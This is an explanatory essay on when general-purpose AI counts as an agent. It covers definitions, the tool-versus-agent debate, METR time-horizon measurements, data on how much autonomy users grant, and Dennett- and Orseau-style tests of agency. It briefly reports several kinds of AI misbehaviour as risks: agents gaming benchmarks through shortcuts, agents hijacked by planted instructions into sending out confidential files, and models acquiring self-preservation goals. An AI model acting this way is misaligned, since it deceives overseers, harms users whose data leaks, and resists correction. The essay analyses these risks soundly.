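# When general-purpose AI counts as an agent: criteria for agency and tests of general ability

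## Tools, agents and general ability

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of a goal. People explain what a tool does, by contrast, by the goals of its user, as when a hammer drives in a nail because the carpenter wants it in. Researchers roughly agree on this much but disagree about what else an agent must have. The question became pressing when companies built language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more text, into products that carry out work as well as write about it. There is also a dispute about general ability, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means competence across the wide range of cognitive tasks that people can do. The two disputes are easy to confuse because the newest systems can do more kinds of things than their predecessors and also do more without supervision.

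Three examples help to distinguish tools, agents and general ability. A thermostat measures a room's temperature and switches the heating on when it falls below a set point. A simple chatbot answers a question and stops, and it cannot change anything outside the conversation. A coding agent is a language model that other software runs in a loop. It receives a bug report, reads the code, edits a file, runs the tests, reads the results and tries again. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reported in *Building effective agents* that its own agents could resolve real problems from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, using only the written description. Systems have become much more capable since then. As of December 2026, the strongest models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have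 also solved famous open problems in mathematics.

Whether the thermostat, the chatbot and the coding agent count as agents depends partly on the definition. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes the standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which calls an agent "just something that acts". The thermostat meets that definition, and so does the chatbot if producing a sentence counts as acting. If an agent must plan, only the coding agent qualifies, and perhaps none of the three does if an agent must have beliefs and desires. People could therefore agree on every detail of how the systems work and still disagree about which are agents. Some of the dispute is also factual, because nobody has settled what goes on inside a language model.

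### The basic terms

A goal here means an outcome towards which a system's behaviour is organised. It can come from outside the system, as when a resident sets a thermostat or a programmer files a bug report. Whether a goal set from outside is sufficient for agency is disputed.

A policy is the rule by which a system chooses an action, given what it has observed. A thermostat's policy fits on one line: if the temperature is below 19 degrees, turn the heating on; otherwise, turn it off. For a system with memory, the rule takes in the whole history of observations and returns the next action. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, puts great weight on where the policy comes from. A Kubernetes operator, a program that keeps a set of servers in a desired state, runs for months and corrects faults without being asked, but a developer specified beforehand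 which correction goes with which fault. An agent built on a language model gets a goal in ordinary language and works out a course of action that nobody had listed. Foster concedes that a trained model is itself a fixed mathematical function while it runs, so the agent formally has a fixed policy too, although no person could write it out. The agent still makes a new plan each time.

Autonomy is how far a system operates without human direction or approval. Engineers often use "tool" more narrowly, for any function a model can call, such as a web search or a test runner. In that sense, one agent can be a tool for another. Whether a system is a tool in the broader sense depends partly on the setting. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) points out that doctors may still use an agentic system as a supportive tool, much as they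 use ordinary decision-support software.

By these definitions, the three systems differ quite sharply. A thermostat can run for ten years without anyone approving a decision, so it is almost fully autonomous within its one job, but it has a weak claim to agency and no general ability. The chatbot has broad ability, since it can discuss contract law, check a proof and translate a letter from Portuguese. It has little autonomy, however, because it does nothing until somebody types a message and it leaves the reader to act on its answers.

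The coding agent also shows that autonomy is distinct from agency. Its owner can make it ask permission before each edit or let it run overnight, which changes its autonomy but not its model, loop, goal or skill. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, report an argument by Feng and colleagues that designers can set autonomy independently of capability, and that evaluators should therefore measure how much involvement a system requires from its user. Agency does not require breadth either. If the owner replaced the model with one that could repair only a single kind of bug, the system would still pursue a goal through a series of actions, but it would have almost no general ability.

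Researchers do blur these distinctions, sometimes knowingly. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), an experimental study of whom people see as the cause of an outcome, uses "agent" and "autonomy" almost interchangeably, for the stated reason that autonomy is the only component of agency its scenarios vary. This is reasonable in an experiment but riskier in a general scale. Lassiter and Bent reproduce a scale by Morris and colleagues that runs from AI as a "tool" to AI as an "agent", which it defines as fully autonomous AI. By that definition, a coding agent that waits for approval would not be an agent, and Lassiter and Bent note that this usage departs from the historical one.

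### One word, several uses

Computer scientists have never had a single definition of "agent". Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, traces the word's use in AI to a 1973 paper on "actors", units of a program that communicate by messages. That paper described an actor as an active agent that plays its role on cue and follows a script. Many people would now give something close to this as an example of a non-agent. By 1995 Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings were distinguishing between weak and stronger notions of agency. The weak notion requires autonomy, interaction with other agents, timely responses and some initiative. The stronger one adds human-like properties such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. They also warned that "agent" might become a "noise term".

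As a remedy, Bent proposes three minimum requirements. A system must change its environment in a lasting and measurable way, pursue goals through several planned steps while adapting as conditions change, and keep a record of its environment's state that persists between interactions. The thermostat changes the room, but it fails because it does not plan or keep a record. Bent explicitly rules out simple chatbots. Language models with access to tools are an edge case whose status depends on how they are built, and a coding agent that edits files and keeps track of its progress would probably pass. Bent does not apply the requirements quite evenly. Bent excludes old-fashioned expert systems partly because they cannot learn, but learning is not one of the requirements, and a robot vacuum cleaner that cannot learn from experience still counts as an agent.

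The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* begins with a very broad sense of the word, in which anything that brings about a change in something else is an agent, and then sets out the narrower sense that most philosophers use, in which agency means performing intentional actions. Suppose a woman turns on a light and unknowingly alerts a burglar. She turned on the light intentionally. Alerting the burglar is also something she did, but only because it was the same event as, or resulted from, something she did intentionally. A thermostat performs no intentional actions, so on this view it heats the room only in the way that the sun does. On the standard theory, an action is intentional when mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. The entry also describes the objection that this is too demanding, since simple organisms seem capable of agency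 without representing anything in their minds. One reply is that intentional agency is just one kind of agency, though an important one.

Whether the coding agent has beliefs and desires depends heavily on how those are defined. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) counts as a belief any internal representation of how the world is, and as a desire any representation of a state to be brought about, or any ranking of such states. On these definitions, the paper argues, there are good reasons to regard many AI systems as agents with beliefs and desires. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, summarises a symposium at which the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi argued that language models reproduce statistical patterns in text and have no beliefs, desires or intentions, however much they behave like something that does. The main disagreement is over whether a belief is more than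 an internal state that represents how things are and guides what the system does next. If that is all a belief is, experiments can test whether a system has beliefs, and a coding agent's record of which tests have failed looks like a fair candidate for one. If a belief requires something more, no amount of successful bug-fixing will settle whether the agent has any.

Lawyers use "agent" in another sense, to mean someone who acts for another person, the principal, as an estate agent acts for a seller. *Governing AI Agents* cites Lord Herschell, a British judge, who was already complaining in 1897 that no word was more constantly abused.

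Companies still draw on the legal sense of "agent" when they describe their products. Lassiter and Bent compare two of these descriptions. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic defines them as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage" and keep control of how they do the task. OpenAI's definition describes what the customer gets, a finished job with little supervision, while Anthropic's describes how the system works, in particular whether the model or a programmer's script chooses the next step.

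Suppose a programmer writes a script that sends every bug report to a language model for diagnosis, sends the diagnosis back with a request for a repair, and installs the result. The script accomplishes a task independently on somebody's behalf, so it meets OpenAI's opening definition, which is broad enough to include a thermostat. Anthropic would call the script a workflow because the code fixes its path. The rest of OpenAI's guide is stricter and would also exclude the script. It requires the language model to manage the workflow, select tools as the situation changes and recognise when the job is complete, and it states that simple chatbots "are not agents". The two companies give fairly similar engineering advice, although their short definitions differ a good deal. Both define an agent as a product that includes a language model, so a robot vacuum cleaner or a chess program could never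 qualify, whatever it did.

Governments have tended to describe agentic AI in psychological terms. *Mind The Gap* (2026) collects official descriptions from the European Commission, New South Wales, New Zealand and elsewhere of systems that reason, decide and make judgment calls. The paper objects that these texts regulate a deliberating mind that forms intentions spontaneously, that no such mind exists, and that a system's instructions, permissions and surrounding software strictly limit what it does. The warning against attributing a mind to software is fair. The argument from these limits is weaker, since a junior employee also works within instructions and permissions and still makes choices, just as a coding agent allowed to edit only one folder still has to decide what to write there.

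### What depends on the answer

Dominic Martin, an ethics professor who spoke at the same symposium as Hattiangadi, recommended that debates about AI start from the practical question at stake and leave the metaphysics until later. One such question is how to predict a system. People can predict a thermostat from its rule. Nobody can predict a coding agent by reading the billions of numbers in its model, but people can often predict from its goal that it will keep trying things until the tests pass. The goal also helps them predict unwelcome behaviour. Lassiter and Bent cite work by Kapoor and colleagues according to which agents often exploit shortcuts to raise their benchmark scores, which a person would hardly look for in a system that only answered questions. Ordinary users still find prediction hard. In a study by Shome and colleagues, which Lassiter and Bent also describe, some participants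 hesitated to give an agent any instruction because they could not tell how far it would go.

The distinction between tools and agents also matters for responsibility. When a tool does harm, people hold its user or maker responsible. This is harder when a system chooses its own steps, because neither the user nor the maker may have foreseen the harmful one. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability, argues that the law can single out an AI system if it acts like a competent agent that seeks goals and responds to incentives, whether or not it is conscious or a person. According to *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024), most philosophers think AI agents cannot bear moral responsibility, because they have no real goals and so nobody can expect them to justify what they do. These two positions are compatible, since the law could have rules for a coding agent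 while only people are morally blamed for its mistakes.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems by how much control the user gives up, and argues that risks to people increase with each level. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next; at the highest, the model writes and runs new code. A reader may catch a wrong sentence from a chatbot, but in a system that acts in many steps, an early error feeds into later ones and they compound. Some risks arise in this form only when a system can act. For example, a malicious third party can hijack an agent with planted instructions and have it send out confidential files. Foster adds the risk of runaway consumption of computing resources.

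These risks come from autonomy combined with the power to change things, so a system could fail every demanding test of agency and still need close supervision. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that AI systems have agency in the philosopher's sense, and base their scale on autonomy for that reason. Hattiangadi, by contrast, thinks the more immediate danger is that people will treat language models as agents when they are not, and trust them accordingly.

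## How a question-answering model becomes a system that acts

A chatbot and a coding agent can run on the same language model, with identical weights. Engineers turn a chatbot into a coding agent in stages, and the later stages don't change the model. One small job can illustrate all the stages. An online shop is charging some customers sales tax twice, and its owner wants that to stop.

### From predicting text to taking actions

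The model starts as a predictor of text. Its developer trains it on an enormous collection of writing, adjusting its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. Formally, training lowers the total of −log p(next token | all the tokens before it), which is large when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. To produce text, a program picks a token using the model's probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. If the shop's owner typed in the complaint about tax at this stage, the model might well continue with a second complaint from another customer, since complaints on web forums tend to be followed by more complaints, and the owner would still have to do nearly all the work.

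The next stage is training by reward. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer adjusts the first model to make highly rated answers more probable. In programming and mathematics, an automatic check, such as running the code's tests, can replace the raters. Reward training scores a whole answer on its quality, rather than scoring each token against existing text as prediction training does. The model now replies to the complaint with a likely cause and a corrected line of code. A programmer still has to find the file, paste in the line, run the tests and, when one fails, copy the error message back into the conversation.

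The action loop automates these errands. Engineers wrap the model in software called a scaffold, which adds a list of tools and the format for requesting one to the model's input. The model still only produces text. When that text contains a request in the right format, such as a search of the shop's code for the word "tax", the scaffold runs the search, adds the result to the text so far and runs the model again on all of it. The cycle continues until the model produces an answer with no request in it or reaches a limit on time or tokens. Here, the search finds two places that add tax. The model requests an edit that deletes one of them, then a test run, in which a test for overseas orders fails. It then requests edits that restore the deleted line and change a condition elsewhere, a second attempt that nobody specified in advance. The programmer states the job, approves each action and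 reads the finished repair.

All the information the model has during a session is in its input, which is lost when the session ends. To give the system memory, the scaffold saves notes to a file and loads them at the start of the next session. If the accounts department reports a similar fault a week later, the new session can start from a note that invoices use the same tax function. People still start the sessions, but they now also have to check the notes, because a mistake in them carries over into later work.

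The last stage is permission to act without approval for each step. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by default users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, must approve each action, but they can switch to automatic approval. With automatic approval and access to the live website, the agent can repair the shop while everybody is asleep. The owner chooses the job and the limits beforehand, and can interrupt the agent while it works or clean up afterwards.

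The tax-repairing system meets Bent's minimum requirements for an agent only once it has a loop, which lets it make changes over several steps, and a memory, which gives it a lasting record. The language model's training ended before either existed. By that standard, agency belongs to the assembled system rather than to the language model alone.

### Whether advanced AI could remain a tool

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed building AI that advises its user instead of acting. He was criticising the Singularity Institute, a research group that feared an advanced AI would pursue its goals with disastrous results. *Tools versus agents* quotes his definitions, in which a "tool AI" and an "agent AI" both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. The tool then summarises the calculation for its user,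 including the likely intermediate outcomes and other actions that would score well, while the agent carries out the best action. If a tool asked to prevent human suffering came up with two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases, a person could read its summary and reject the first. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. In a passage reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he says it is far more intelligent than he is at planning routes but has no "utility" that it seeks to maximise.

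Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, replied that the comparison with Google Maps hides the difficulty. Drivers know what makes a route good and can usually spot a bad one. A plan to end disease would have too many consequences to list, so the system would have to select the ones worth mentioning. To select well, it would need a good model of what people care about, and Yudkowsky thought that building this model was much of what made a safe agent hard to build. A human reviewer would therefore add less protection than Karnofsky hoped.

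Events have partly supported Karnofsky, since systems with broad ability first reached the public as chatbots that only answered questions. Many people who expected general intelligence to require agency had not foreseen this. But his distinction was easy to overcome in practice, because going from "summarise" to "execute" took only ordinary software around the same model. Yudkowsky's argument was about superhuman plans and has not been tested at that level, but a mild version of the problem already appears in everyday use. Among requests to use a tool that reached Claude through Anthropic's public programming interface, people were involved in some way in 87% of those on the simplest tasks but only 67% of those on complex ones. One reason Anthropic offers is that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

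Agents might outcompete tool AIs even if the tools are safe. Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that a system that has to wait for a person is slower and costs more to run, so competitors will remove the person. Agents should also become more capable, because a system that can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run and what to compute next will learn more than one that only receives questions. Gwern also did not think that a pure question-answerer was reliably safe. For instance, it could make its own questions easier by bringing about changes that make the world more predictable.

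The commercial half of this prediction looks right. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used about $2,400 worth of coding agents a day at list prices in October 2026, up 62% in a month. Researchers were asked in separate questions how much of their team's computing power and how much of its headcount they would give up to keep frontier agents for three months, and the median answers were 30% and 40%. The argument about capability has done less well, since models acquired much of their breadth by predicting existing text that they did not choose. Its best support comes from reward training on tasks with automatic checks, where models learn from the results of their own attempts.

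In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed an alternative to both a single giant tool and a single giant agent. He called it "comprehensive AI services": many systems, each doing a bounded job with limited time and resources, which together can do anything a general agent could, including developing new services. Some of these services might be agents, but none would need an open-ended goal. Companies have not built this collection of specialised systems, since one general model now writes code, answers legal questions and translates letters. But the way these models are used is closer to what Drexler described. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the same OpenAI figures, more than two-thirds of the company's researchers were running at least four agents at once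 by mid-October, and over a tenth were running at least sixteen. These agents mostly do bounded jobs, many of which help to develop the next AI system. The people assigning the work set these limits, however, and a longer or vaguer assignment loosens them without any change to the model.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's models, and his colleagues returned to the tool idea in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They argue that a model trained to imitate and please people may pick up human-like goals, including self-preservation. Their alternative, "Scientist AI", has two parts. A world model proposes theories that would explain the observed data, and an inference machine uses those theories to give the probability that an answer is true. The system would treat a sentence on a website as evidence that somebody wrote it and try to explain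 why, rather than just learning to write similar sentences. Scientists could use it for research. It could also act as a guardrail for an agent, estimating how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and blocking the action if the probability is too high.

The guardrail is a good answer to Gwern, because a company can keep its profitable agent and add the check. A harder problem is that Scientist AI can be turned into an agent in the same way. A programmer could repeatedly ask it which edit would most probably make the tests pass and have a script carry out each answer. The result would be an agent, even though the model has no goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues' design could still be valuable for keeping unwanted goals out of the model, but only the people who run it could prevent its use in such a loop. The most widely used systems are still trained through imitation and reward.

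### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, produces the best-known measurements of what these systems can do unaided. It introduced its method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Skilled people attempt a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the time they take measures each task's difficulty. An agent then attempts the same tasks, typically six times each. METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t:

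p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If b is 1, the agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter of that length.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent runs. Agents usually finish several times faster. An agent's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

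The 2025 paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and put leading models at around 110 minutes. Progress then sped up. Cotra (2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*) predicted in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, when Claude Opus 4.5 was at about five. Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6 at about twelve hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May, reached about sixteen hours at a 50% success rate. A chart reproduced in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts it at about four hours at an 80% success rate. METR considers estimates above sixteen hours unreliable because its task set contains too few tasks that the newest models fail.

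METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and finds that some abilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse where success required judgment. When models designed new tests for AI systems, METR's staff found none of the tests useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

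Statisticians and other analysts have found the trend more robust than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in human completion times and for people's failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting the failures raised the horizons by 28–47%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

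The larger doubt is whether METR's tasks resemble real work. OpenAI estimates that by October 2026 its agents could complete 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. That implies a 50% success rate on tasks of perhaps two to three hours, far shorter than the sixteen hours Mythos Preview had reached on METR's tasks months earlier. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes in OpenAI's data, after an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests, and on tasks of about nine minutes in similar data from Google. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

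Naam goes too far in concluding that the benchmark charts are wrong. We should expect a gap between the benchmark and company figures, because METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and its human times come from people new to the project, who can take several times longer than an insider. METR also warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean eight hours of a professional's ordinary work. The company data have weaknesses too, since researchers may hand over harder jobs as the agents improve. Both sets of figures show rapid improvement. Success also depends heavily on the kind of task. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring a model's training and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

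### How much autonomy people grant

Anthropic measured how much independence users allow its models by analysing millions of interactions, mostly from late 2025 and early 2026. In Claude Code, the median turn, from when the agent starts working to when it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. At the 99.9th percentile, turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January, then shortened somewhat. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users' trust and ambition were changing as well as the technology.

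New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet the more experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from checking every step to stepping in when something went wrong. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Of almost a million tool requests from other companies' software, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. The percentages are rough because Claude itself made these classifications and Anthropic could not see everything its customers' systems did.

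Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. This is plausible, but comparing METR's hours with these minutes doesn't support it, because the hours measure how hard a task is for a person, while the minutes measure how long a machine ran.

Neither measurement can show whether a system is an agent. A pocket calculator can do in a moment a sum that would take a person all afternoon, yet nobody considers it an agent. METR excludes work that splits into independent pieces, and its typical long task involves repairing a complicated system in which each fix reveals a new fault. Success at such tasks is good evidence that a system can adjust its actions over many steps, which some definitions of agency require. But it doesn't show whether the system has beliefs, or whether a goal that somebody typed in counts as its own. Someone who denies that language models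 have beliefs or intentions, as Hattiangadi does, could therefore accept all of METR's published figures.

Permission has even less to do with agency, since switching approvals on or off changes only a system's autonomy. A prisoner has very little permission to act but is still an agent. Anthropic's study could not have tested this point, because it defined an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions.

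## Judging agency by which explanation predicts behaviour best

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that a system has beliefs and goals if assuming that it has them predicts its behaviour well enough. This test doesn't require first settling what goes on inside the system. It sounds too easy, and much of the later work has been about what "well enough" should mean. One group of computer scientists turned the idea into a calculation that compares a description in terms of goals with a plain rule from inputs to outputs.

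### Three ways to predict a machine

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, asked how a person playing chess against a computer might predict its next move. She could take what Dennett called the physical stance and work from the state of the computer's circuits and the laws of nature. This would succeed in principle, but there are far too many variables, and people mostly take this stance towards a computer when it breaks down ("nothing will happen, because it isn't plugged in"). She could take the design stance and follow the program's instructions, assuming that every part works as it should, but even in 1971 the best chess programs were too complicated for their own designers to do this. Finally, she could take the intentional stance, treating the computer as a rational player that wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and work out the best move for such a player. This is the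 best method she has, although it fails whenever the program plays badly.

One person can take the intentional stance towards a computer when playing against it, the design stance when rewriting its program and the physical stance when repairing it. Dennett concluded that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategy someone uses to predict it. Asked whether the computer really had beliefs, he replied that the player would make the same calculation whatever she called the states she attributed to it.

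In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett argued that being reliably predictable from the intentional stance is all there is to having beliefs, and that whether someone is predictable in this way is an objective fact. His position takes something from each of two familiar views. One treats having a particular belief as an objective fact about a person's insides, like having a virus. The other treats it as a matter of interpretation, like having style.

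*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three cases from Dennett's work. Newton's laws predict the whole path of a falling stone, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground would not explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple and predict the same behaviour. For the third case, a game-playing computer, the paper uses AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Its policy network, which proposes a move for a given position, plays at a high level even without searching through future moves. A mechanical description of the network would be a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while its goal, to win at Go, takes a few words to state. The network reacts only to the current position, so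 it would fail Bent's requirement that an agent plan several steps, yet the intentional stance suits few systems so well.

In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett allows explanations in terms of beliefs and wants only where they unify facts that a mechanical account would leave unconnected. An animal looks for food in many different ways, in response to many different stimuli, and physiology alone would not reveal what these episodes have in common. A thermostat has one mechanism that covers every case, so we unify nothing by saying that it closed the switch because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees, wanted 65 and thought that closing the switch would help. A coding agent meets this test better, because searching, editing and running tests have little in common except that they help to repair the bug.

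### Turning the stances into a probability

Orseau and colleagues set the design stance aside and compared the other two. In their terms, a device is a system described directly by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent is a system described by what it tries to maximise. An observer records the inputs x and outputs y and asks how probable each kind of description makes those outputs:

M_d(y|x) = Σ w_d · d(y|x), summed over all devices d

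M_g(y|x) = Σ w_u · π_u(y|x), summed over all goals u

Here d(y|x) is the probability that device d would produce the outputs y when given the inputs x, and w_d is the weight the observer gives that device beforehand. In the second line, π_u is the policy of an approximately rational agent with goal u, and w_u is the prior weight of that goal. M_d and M_g are therefore weighted averages, or mixtures, over everything the observer is willing to consider. If the observer starts with a probability of one half for each kind of system, Bayes' rule gives

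P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y|x) / (M_g(y|x) + M_d(y|x))

A mixture must spread its probability over all the behaviour it allows for, so it predicts well only if it gave a good share of that probability to what the system did.

Orseau and colleagues tested this in a small simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons, where an experimenter steers a triangle up, down, left or right. Their devices respond only to the kind of cell in front of them (six kinds) and their own last move (four). That makes 24 situations with four possible responses to each, or about 280 trillion fixed rules. The device mixture has to learn the right rule from the triangle's path. The first time a situation comes up, each response has a probability of 1/4. If the triangle has responded the same way each of the n times a situation has come up, the probability that it does so again is (n+1)/(n+4).

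The agents have four possible goals, one for each balloon. A program works out the best moves towards each goal, and the agent makes one of them with probability 1 − ε, where ε is its error rate. Since the observer doesn't know ε, the calculation averages over every value from 0 to 1. For an agent that makes a best move on all T steps, the average of (1 − ε)^T is 1/(T+1), so the probability of perfect navigation falls only slowly as T grows, although it falls further wherever two moves are equally good.

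The results are negative log likelihoods, −ln M, so a lower number means a better prediction. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the device mixture scored 18.16 and the agent mixture 11.31. If the two explanations start out equally likely, that difference of 6.85 makes the odds in favour of an agent e^6.85, or about 940 to 1. The table gives the results for the other paths as well, with odds calculated the same way.

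| Path | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent, 940 to 1 |
| Slow route to the blue balloon, 66 steps | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent, 98,000 to 1 |
| Running in circles, 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | device, over 200 million to 1 |
| Random moves, 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | device, 12 to 1 |
| Changing goals, if agents can switch | 64.49 | 30.30 | agent, 700 trillion to 1 |
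| Changing goals, if agents cannot switch | 64.49 | 92.14 | device, a trillion to 1 |

A few reflexes can easily account for running in circles, which is hard to describe as an attempt to get anywhere. For random movement, which fits neither description, the probability that the triangle is a device is only 0.92. The slow route took 66 steps where 36 would have been enough, yet it produced much higher odds in favour of an agent than the efficient route did, because a longer record contains more evidence. The odds measure how confident an observer should be that the triangle is an agent, not how much of an agent it is.

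On the last path, the triangle headed for one balloon, turned back before reaching it and went to the green one. An agent with a single fixed goal would have to be making mistakes for much of that journey, so a device is the better explanation. Orseau and colleagues then allowed the agent to change its goal at step t with probability 1/(t+1), and an agent became the better explanation of the same path by an enormous margin. A high probability of "device" therefore means only that no agent on the observer's list fits well, and a cleverer observer might add one that does.

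### How much depends on the observer

Starting from even odds is also a choice, and it affects the result. An observer who began by thinking that only one moving triangle in a thousand is an agent would still end up just below 50% after seeing the straight path. More data usually overcomes this kind of disagreement. On the slow route, the same observer would finish about 99% sure that the triangle is an agent.

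A difference in computing power is harder to overcome. In a story from Dennett's *The intentional stance*, a Martian and a human both predict a car journey. The Martian laboriously calculates from physics how the car will slow down at a junction to avoid a collision. The human just assumes that the driver who got out to buy a bottle will get back in and drive to the house. The human's prediction looks like magic to anyone who doesn't know about the intentional stance. But the Martian can predict the journey without it, which raises the question of whether the driver is then any less of an agent.

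A version of this problem appears in the mathematics. Orseau and colleagues consider an ideal observer with unlimited computing power, who gives each computable device a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the length of its description in bits. This observer can describe any agent as a device by writing out a general planning program and adding the goal. The device description is longer than the agent description only by the length of the planner, which limits the odds in favour of an agent, however long the observer watches. One remedy is to penalise descriptions that take a long time to run, but then everything may start to look like an agent, because the agent descriptions are not penalised for the time spent planning. Orseau and colleagues suggest offsetting this with a penalty for agents, such as doubling the effective length of each goal. They offer no neutral way to set the penalty, and they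 call their definition of agency a relative one.

The list of permitted goals matters just as much. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) proved that for any deterministic behaviour there is some combination of goal and beliefs for which that behaviour is the only optimal one. In their proof, the system "believes" that it will lose any chance of success if it ever does anything other than what it in fact does. One can assign such a goal and beliefs to a stone as easily as to a chess program. McGregor and colleagues present the result as a challenge to anyone trying to identify agents from their behaviour, and they name Orseau's method as an example. Their companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), questions whether agents and non-agents can be told apart in this way even in principle.

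The theorem rules out defining an agent as anything that acts optimally for some goal. It is less of a problem for a method that penalises complex explanations. A goal that spells out the stone's entire path takes about as long to state as the path itself, so explaining the stone as an agent is no simpler than explaining it as a device. Such goals never came up in the grid world because the experimenters allowed only four goals. Still, someone has to decide what counts as a simple goal. McGregor and colleagues admit that their framework cannot yet separate fruitful attributions from silly ones, and suspect that the answer involves limits on how much a system can compute or remember.

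### The rock in the pipe

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two further objections. First, if a rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, a test based only on behaviour may mistake it for an agent, because no agent that wanted to stop the water could do better. Second, when a system has only a few possible behaviours, every description of them is already about as short as it can be, so there is nothing to compress.

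The rock is mainly an example of the second problem. Suppose that at each step it could either stay or move, and it stays for T steps. Under Orseau and colleagues' formulas, a device model with a single situation to learn and an agent model whose goal is a blocked pipe both assign this record a probability of 1/(T+1). The probability that the rock is an agent therefore stays at its starting value of one half, however long anyone watches. This is better than a wrong answer, but most people would want a theory of agency to tell them whether a rock is an agent. The same problem arises with real agents that make few choices. A juror may think for a month and then cast one vote, which gives an observer only one bit of information.

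The first objection is more serious for a system with richer behaviour. Imagine a clockwork toy wound up to follow the straight path to the magenta balloon. Its path is identical to the triangle's, so it gets the same odds of 940 to 1. If someone moved the balloon, the toy would still go to the old spot. Orseau's observer could include such a trial in the record, and the odds would then fall, but the definition doesn't require it. Kenton and colleagues build the trial in by defining agents as systems that would act differently if their actions had different consequences.

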